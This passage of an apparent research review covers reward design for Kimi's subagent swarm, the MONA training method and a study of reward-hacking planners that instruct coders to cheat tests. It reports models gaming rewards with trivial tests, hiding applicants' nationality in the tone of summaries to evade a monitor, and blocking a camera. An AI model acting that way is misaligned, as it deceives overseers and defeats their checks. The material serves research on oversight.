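| Orchestrator works alone | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Three useful subagents | 0.3 | 1 | 1.26 | 1 |
| Works alone, plus ten subagents that rarely finish | 1 | 0.2 | 1.24 | 1 |
| Works alone, plus ten subagents with trivial tasks | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1 |

With the finishing term included, the third attempt scores just below the second. The fourth still scores highest, because trivial subtasks are easy to finish. An orchestrator can raise its reward by adding such subtasks as long as either weight is above zero, which is a good reason to reduce both weights to zero during training, as Moonshot did. After that, this padding neither raises nor lowers the reward.

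Zhang calls the two extra terms temporary scaffolds and notes that Moonshot hasn't disclosed the schedule for removing them. Zhang also describes $r_{\text{parallel}}$ as a reward for genuine speedup, whereas Moonshot's report defines it as a reward for creating subagents. The difference matters because trivial subagents wouldn't earn a reward for speedup.

### Critical steps

Training also limits how long an attempt can take, measured in *critical steps*. In each stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $m_t$ steps of its own, usually one, and may launch a group of subagents, the $i$-th of which takes $s_{t,i}$ steps. The stage lasts until the slowest subagent finishes, so an attempt with $T$ stages costs

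$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}\bigr).$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which take 4, 10 and 6 steps. This counts as 1 + 10 = 11 steps. If it divides the same 20 steps into 7, 7 and 6, the count falls to 1 + 7 = 8. If it does all 20 steps itself, the count is 20.

Adding a useless fourth subagent wouldn't lower any of these numbers, so it wouldn't help the orchestrator stay within the limit. It would raise the measure if it ran longer than the others or in a separate stage, but not if it ran alongside them for five steps. The measure therefore removes most of the benefit of useless subagents without reliably penalizing them. It also depends only on the lengths of the subtasks, so a sensible division and an arbitrary one get the same value if their longest branches are equally long.

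Moonshot chose training tasks that are hard to finish within the limit without dividing them, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts don't tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. With a limit of 15 critical steps, for example, the orchestrator would fail the 20-step task above if it worked alone, but either division would fit within the limit. Rewarding only success would then favour dividing the task.

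### After the extra rewards end

*Kimi K2.5* plots accuracy and the level of parallelism during training, and both rise gradually, so the orchestrator doesn't seem to have returned to working alone as the extra rewards faded. But the plot doesn't show when the weights on those rewards reached zero, and Moonshot reports no comparison with a run that kept the extra rewards or never had them.

The limit on critical steps also continued to favour parallel work, so the plot doesn't show whether the orchestrator would keep dividing tasks if only the final result mattered and time didn't. The plot measures how much work ran in parallel, not whether the divisions were sensible.

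### Results against a single agent

Moonshot compares the swarm with K2.5 working as a single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (item-level F1) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

WideSearch tasks involve filling a table with facts from the web, and item-level F1 scores the individual entries. The report's introduction gives the single agent's score as 72.8%. Moonshot chose the tasks in its own benchmark to reward parallel work.

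Much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp depends on how the single agent handles a long history. In the comparison above, a task counted as failed if it outgrew the model's context of 256,000 tokens. When the single agent could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, which cut the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The single agent could not do this on WideSearch, so some of the swarm's gain there may also come from giving each subagent its own context.

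The swarm could also do far more work in total. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator had at most 15 steps, but each subagent had up to 100.

The claimed speedup of up to 4.5 times is in the time taken to reach a given F1 score on WideSearch, again compared with a single agent. The swarm reached 30% 3 times as fast and 70% 4.5 times as fast. These figures measure waiting time, not the total compute used by all the subagents. Moonshot doesn't compare the swarm with an orchestrator that has the same tools but no PARL training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the training.

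### SwarmBench: more parallel work, but not always more time saved

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks. Its parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once, counting only the time when at least one is running. Its parallelism gain is the total time spent on model and tool calls divided by the time the task took from start to finish.

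Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate, as its training would suggest. But its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that time savings depend on how well the orchestrator organises the work, including whether it avoids unnecessary waiting and repetition.

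Their formula doesn't support the claim about repeated work. If each step in the uneven example takes one minute, the gain is 21/11, or about 1.9. Adding a subagent that repeats the ten-minute subtask raises the gain to 31/11, or about 2.8, although the user waits just as long. Time between groups of subagents is a more likely reason for a high rate and a lower gain, because the rate leaves out periods when no subagents are running.

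Kimi K2.5 also ranked ninth of the ten models on accuracy, with an average score of 32.8 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4. On downloading files, a kind of task Moonshot had used in training, it scored 36.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 87.8. It did better on diagnosing software failures and on a treasure hunt that required subagents with different roles, coming second to GPT-5.4 on both.

These scores come from a demanding test of what PARL taught the model. In SwarmBench the orchestrator can't use tools itself, and its subagents are six smaller models from other companies. Kimi K2.5 learned to assign work to frozen copies of itself, so it may misjudge what other models can do.

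Gao and colleagues also compared a swarm orchestrated by Claude Haiku 4.5 with a single Haiku agent that kept revising its work until it had spent as much as the swarm. The swarm did better on three of the four kinds of task tested. However, the swarm could use the other five models as subagents, so the division of labour may not explain its whole advantage.

### Later versions of Kimi

K2.6, from April 2026, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*. Moonshot didn't disclose how K2.6's training differed from K2.5's. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm*, from the time of the next version, K3, still lists PARL as the training method. It also gives a figure of 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps, which matches the K2.5 result and may not be a new measurement.

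On some tasks, better models have reduced the need for a swarm. Moonshot AI's July 2026 announcement, *Kimi K3*, reports a BrowseComp score of 90.4% with a one-million-token context and no context management. The K2.5 swarm had scored 78.4%. The announcement gives no swarm score for K3, but it includes an example in which more than 20 subagents analysed 391 gravitational-wave events.

### What a person could inspect

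Nobody approves these decompositions before the swarm carries them out. Moonshot's designers rewarded traits they could measure: how many subagents the orchestrator creates, how many subtasks they finish and, through the limit, how long the slowest branch takes. The content of the subtasks affects the reward only through the final score. The swarm's assignments are new for every task, so a person can't read them once and reuse them as they could a workflow found by automatic search.

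A person can still read those assignments. In one example from *Kimi K2.5*, a user wants a web page about 32 videos that show 24 hours of a video game. The orchestrator creates 32 subagents, gives each one a video and tells it where to save its analysis. A reviewer or a simple script could detect whether the swarm had stopped partway by checking that every video has a subagent and an output file.

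The orchestrator then creates nine more subagents to cut clips from the videos. In its reasoning, it plans a 30-second clip of the first battle, from 5:40 to 6:10, but it asks the subagent for only ten seconds. The slip is harmless here, but a similar one would matter if a medical review was supposed to cover thirty years of trials and the orchestrator asked for only ten.

The example is also weak evidence that the model has learned when to split a task, because the orchestrator's reasoning refers to a file of standing instructions to use parallel subagents for videos of 25 MB or more. A person who can't approve each division can therefore still write rules for when to divide a task.

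A reviewer can't tell from the assignments alone whether the subagents did the work or whether the orchestrator used it. Checking the work would require the subagents' own logs, and the reviewer could test whether the orchestrator used it by altering one subagent's message. Frozen subagents can't learn to be lazy, as ReMA's executor did, but the orchestrator can learn to ignore their results.

With 300 subagents, a person is unlikely to read every assignment. SwarmBench uses a language model to grade how the orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The model's instructions list faults such as vague roles, overlapping responsibilities and the same subproblem repeated under different labels. Its scores correlated with a human annotator's at 0.68 to 0.79, so it could help choose which runs a person should examine. The orchestrators scored lowest on combining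 results, so that stage may deserve the most attention.

Inspection after a run also comes too late to prevent harm. Zhang found no method that trains an orchestrator to be easier for people to steer during a run. Moonshot AI lists "excessive proactiveness" among the limitations of K3, which may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous. The company recommends putting explicit limits in the prompt or an instruction file, but a model can fail to follow them. Since every assignment goes through the same tool, a developer could enforce approval more strictly by writing code that holds assignments until a person accepts them.

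## MONA and planner–coder teams: when an early step is shaped by a later score

Kimi K2.5's orchestrator learned how to divide tasks by training on the score of the finished work. Such training can also teach a model to write early steps that raise the later score without improving the work. A designer can prevent this by not using the later score to train the early step. Hussain and colleagues did this for their report planner, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, studied the idea as a general training method.

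MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is short-sighted because each step is trained only on its own reward. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, so the approval is far-sighted. The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action at step $i$ that maximises

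$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right],$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA looks for the action that maximises

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A},$$

where $r_i^I$ is the reward for the step's immediate result and $r_i^A$ is the overseer's approval. In practice, the training code cuts every attempt into single steps and treats each one as a complete attempt.

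Ordinary training and MONA both reward a step for its future usefulness. Ordinary training measures that usefulness by what happened next, while MONA relies on what the overseer expected to happen. If a strategy helps only in ways the overseer can't foresee, MONA doesn't reward the model for starting it.

### A choice between easy and thorough tests

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The later score is the share of those tests that the program passes. Easy tests get an approval of 0.2 and lead to a later score of 1.0, while thorough tests get 0.8 and lead to 0.6. Approval counts for a tenth as much as the later score, as in one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

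| Tests | Approval | Later score | Total in ordinary training | MONA's reward for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.02 + 1.0 = 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.08 + 0.6 = 0.68 | 0.08 |

Unlike ordinary training, which favours the easy tests, MONA favours the thorough ones. It still trains the coding step on the later score, but that score no longer affects how the model writes tests.

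Which tests ordinary training favours depends on the weight given to approval. If approval counted as much as the later score, the totals would be 1.2 for easy tests and 1.4 for thorough ones, so ordinary training would favour thorough tests too. With a weight of $w$, easy tests win when $0.2w + 1.0 > 0.8w + 0.6$, which means $w < 2/3$. A designer could raise the weight, but to choose a high enough value they would need to know how much easy tests can add to the later score. Under MONA, thorough tests win at any positive weight.

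### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues ran this kind of task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on 649 short Python problems. The model first wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the model scored each test for whether its input was valid and its expected output correct. The model then wrote the program and received a reward equal to the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The researchers told the model in its prompts that it was a "bad programmer", because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

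Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, with ten runs each. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was repeating one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, its test used a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. The ordinarily trained model later settled on programs that returned a constant. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on higher-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

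The scores for the tests are a form of process supervision, and they didn't stop the cheating under ordinary training. A perfect set of tests earned only 0.1 more than a worthless one, which is as much as the model could gain by making its program 50 characters shorter.

Unlike in the example above, the rater in this experiment was not told to check whether the tests covered the problem, so a correct test could earn full marks even if it appeared ten times. MONA's rewards therefore did little to encourage thorough tests. The model probably kept writing varied tests because it already tended to, and nothing pushed it toward easier ones. A model that wrote narrow tests from the start might have continued to do so under MONA.

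The two models' tests began to differ before the training curves clearly showed any cheating. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letters of every word. The ordinarily trained model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested sentences and single letters. Someone who had approved the plan "write tests, then write code" could check during training whether the tests were narrowing in this way, even while the model was still carrying out both steps.

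### Hidden information in a loan summary

In the second experiment, the model read a loan application and wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, which was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Checking whether income exceeded expenses gave the right decision only 70% of the time. The model scored 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if it ignored nationality. A frozen model monitored the summaries and penalised any that mentioned nationality or hinted at it.

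With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly while its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The MONA model also avoided the monitor's penalties and scored about 0.4. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application, so the correct decision stayed the same. The ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, so its decisions must have depended on nationality. The MONA model's reward hardly changed. Each method had five runs.

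The summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. In the summary, these figures became "a very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application described a Welsh woman, but "very little disposable income" that needed careful consideration when it described an English woman.

The meaning of the summarising step had changed, although the summaries contained no forbidden word. A reviewer who read only one of the teacher's summaries would probably have found nothing wrong, but the difference is visible when the two summaries are compared.

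The penalty for mentioning nationality probably didn't cause the concealment. *MONA three month later*, a 2025 follow-up post, reports that the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty in one experiment, so the model got a higher reward for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality through tone, with almost the same results. The post speculates that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality in a loan decision, so hiding it was easier to learn. If so, removing the monitor wouldn't make such a model's summaries honest.

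An unfinished study, *Do models say what they learn?*, found something similar after training a 7-billion-parameter model on loan decisions with simple biases, such as approving every Canadian. The model came to decide entirely by attributes such as nationality or gender but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning.

### Freezing the second step doesn't remove the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues also tried using a frozen model to produce the approval. It read each summary and made a decision, and the score for that decision became the summary's approval. The training was still short-sighted, but the model being trained again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone.

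The planners in AgentFlow and EAGLET also learn from the results of frozen executors, so they could exploit whatever those executors already respond to. In the loan task, for example, an untrained reader already responded to tone.

Another test compared the trained model's decisions with those of an untrained model reading the same summaries. Early in ordinary training, the trained model had only a small advantage, so its summaries were influencing almost any similar model. The advantage later grew to about half of the trained model's reward. By then, the model apparently conveyed nationality from one step to the next in a way that an outside model couldn't use as well. An outside reader making the decision from the summary might therefore detect this kind of hidden information early in training but miss more of it later.

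The researchers also built a bidding game for two agents, expecting ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several signals. In one, an agent opened with a bid of 0.0001 if it could pay more than usual in that auction and 0.01 if it couldn't. The agents never settled on a signal, so the researchers couldn't use the game to test whether MONA prevents collusion.

### What the overseer has to know

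In the third experiment, an agent on a 4×4 grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so an agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can push in both boxes for almost twice the reward.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The calculation confirms the published comparison but doesn't replicate it, because Heath didn't repeat the training runs.

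To test whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick, Farquhar and colleagues started training from an agent that always cheated. MONA removed the cheating in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. They show the best of three runs but say the others were similar.

However, the overseer in these experiments had an unrealistic advantage. The researchers first computed an ideal agent that pushes in only one box, then used its expected future reward as the approval. When they added noise to the approval, the agent performed the task less reliably unless rewards from several more steps could influence it, and those rewards restored some of the incentive to cheat. In one comparison, very noisy approval led to more cheating than no approval at all.

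Heath replaced the ideal overseer with two simple learned models, one predicting whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to the cheating behaviour. The approval was the difference between their predictions. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, so it mostly failed. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole may also be unable to cheat, so longer training could make it competent, teach it to cheat, or both.

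An overseer can also have too much information about the future. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who consults a prediction market, where people bet on how an action will turn out. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

The researchers' advice on where approval can come from has changed. In a 2025 blog post, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah listed prediction markets as an acceptable source. *MONA three month later* warns against using a prediction market to forecast an action's outcome and then rating that outcome. Approval should depend on whether a trusted person can understand why the action should help.

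This requirement also causes MONA's main drawback. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match where expert players first thought one of its moves was a blunder. An overseer would probably have given that move low approval, so MONA would have trained the program to avoid it.

MONA can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action accurately estimates how well the overseer would do if they took over afterwards. Let $Q_o(s,a)$ be the total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then letting the overseer finish. MONA picks the action with the highest $Q_o(s,a)$ in every situation, and a standard result in reinforcement learning then guarantees

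$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_o(s),$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward from situation $s$. An overseer who sometimes plays badly but judges positions well can therefore train a better player. The guarantee concerns measured reward, so it is only as good as the reward itself, and it fails if the overseer misjudges where an action leads.

### Cheating within one step

MONA doesn't help when a model can cheat in a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that checked for each test's input and returned the expected output. The penalty for long programs, not MONA, removed the incentive to do this.

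How much MONA prevents depends on how the designer divides the task. If a planner writes a whole project plan in one step, it can set up a trick in the first paragraph and use it in the last. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can accurately evaluate. They say the steps might have to be short for very capable systems, but that nobody knows what length would be safe.

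A reader of the blog post asked whether the agent would learn to impress its judges instead of getting anything done. One reply described an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on the menu page, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking page, so the agent would waste some time and still get the table. The reply also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many such mistakes. This answer is reasonable if the overseer understands the agent better than the agent understands the overseer. It is less reassuring for a persuasive agent, which can earn approval in a single step by making a bad action sound good.

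MONA is also not guaranteed to prevent every trick that takes several steps. Each step of the trick might look like the best choice at the time, or a model might have goals that its rewards didn't teach it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring over MONA for the systems of the time. But they warned developers not to train on a monitor's penalties together with the final score unless they could tolerate hidden reasoning.

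### A planner that tells a coder to cheat

The loan model had to hide what it was doing because its summary wasn't supposed to mention nationality. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that had no such restriction.

The researchers first trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on synthetic documents about how testing software works, to imitate facts that a model might pick up from its ordinary training data. After ordinary instruction training, they trained the models with 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 hard programming problems. An attempt earned 4 points if it passed the tests and explained its reasoning, plus up to 1 point for format. The testing program had known weaknesses, so code could pass without solving the problem. The researchers measured this with a stricter check that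 did not affect the reward.

After both models learned to cheat as coders, Hu and colleagues had them write plans in ordinary language, without training them as planners. Other models, which had not been trained to cheat, turned the plans into code. Unlike AgentFlow's training, this experiment tests whether a habit learned from final scores in one role carries over to another.

Claude Opus 4.8 read the plans and judged whether each one told the coder to pass the tests without solving the problem. The published percentages match one plan for each of 163 problems that the models hadn't trained on:

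| Planner | Plans that told the coder to cheat | Openly stated | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 117 (71.8%) | 116 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51 (31.3%) | 35 | 16 |

The next table shows the share of problems on which the coder submitted at least one confirmed cheat. A submission counted as a confirmed cheat if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed the stricter check. The coder had either one attempt, up to 16 attempts with the same plan, or up to 16 attempts with the planner revising the plan after each failure.

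| Coder | Qwen planner: one attempt | Qwen planner: same plan | Qwen planner: revised plans | Gemma planner: revised plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0% | 22.3% | 40.9% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 12.9% | 17.4% | 37.2% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 12.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

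When an ordinary Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote the plans, no coder cheated on more than 1% of the problems, so the cheating came from the source planners. But coders often didn't follow the plans. The Qwen source planner's plans included instructions to cheat on 117 problems, and even Llama-3.3-70B, given one attempt at each, produced a confirmed cheat on only about 26. A coder could ignore the instruction, carry it out badly or solve the problem properly anyway.

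Revised plans made most of the open models cheat more. Repeated failure may have made the planner, the coder or both more likely to cheat. For the commercial models, most of the increase appeared even when the first plan stayed the same, so extra attempts and messages about failed tests were probably enough to cause it.

Seeing code had a stronger effect on some models than reading a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions when it could see three to ten of the Qwen model's passing programs from other problems. With the Qwen planner's instructions, it cheated on 6% to 10% of problems. The code-sharing experiment also shows that training on final scores mattered. Models that had only read the documents, or had only gone through the reinforcement learning, spread almost no cheating.

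MONA wouldn't have prevented the original habit, because a coder could earn the full reward with one dishonest submission. It could help if a developer later trained the planner with it, because the coder's test results wouldn't affect the planner's reward. An overseer would still have to recognise a cheating plan and give it a low score.

### Would a reviewer have caught it?

A reviewer who read the Qwen planner's plans and knew that the tests were supposed to check the code would probably have caught nearly all the cheating. The judge counted a plan as open only if it stated that the aim was to get around the tests. The Gemma planner's plans would have been harder to review, because 16 of its 51 cheating plans hid the trick or presented it as an ordinary part of the solution.

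The audit may make the reviewer's job look easier than it is. The judge's instructions included a list of common tricks to look for. Ordinary users have no such list, and He and colleagues found that people trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones. All the plan labels come from one model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a disguise fooled it, the plan counted as honest, so the number of disguised plans could be higher. Hu and colleagues had people check a sample of the judge's labels for the models' reasoning, but they report no such check for the plans.

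Still, plans seem to be a better place to look for cheating than a model's reasoning. When the Gemma model cheated as a coder, it hid or disguised the trick in its written reasoning almost every time. As a planner, it stated the trick openly in about two-thirds of its cheating plans. This is probably because a coder can use a trick without mentioning it, while a planner has to explain it to a separate model.

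Training the planner and coder together on the final score could remove this advantage. The loan model's two steps were trained together, and its summaries came to carry information that an outside reader couldn't fully use. A planner and coder could similarly develop a harmless-looking phrase that leads to cheating. Hu and colleagues didn't train their planners and coders together, so the openness of these plans is weak evidence about teams trained that way.

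A reviewer would also need to read more than the first plan, because a planner with up to 16 attempts can revise its instructions up to 15 times on one problem. The audit seems to cover only one plan per problem.

Hu and colleagues tested reviews of the code but not of the plans. When they asked coders to check whether their own code really solved the problem, every coder cheated less, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewing models stopped most of the cheating code, and several let almost none through, though they also rejected some honest solutions. Most of these reviewers accepted more cheating code when told in the prompt that the code had passed all its tests. Human reviewers usually see test results too, so it may help to have them judge the code first.
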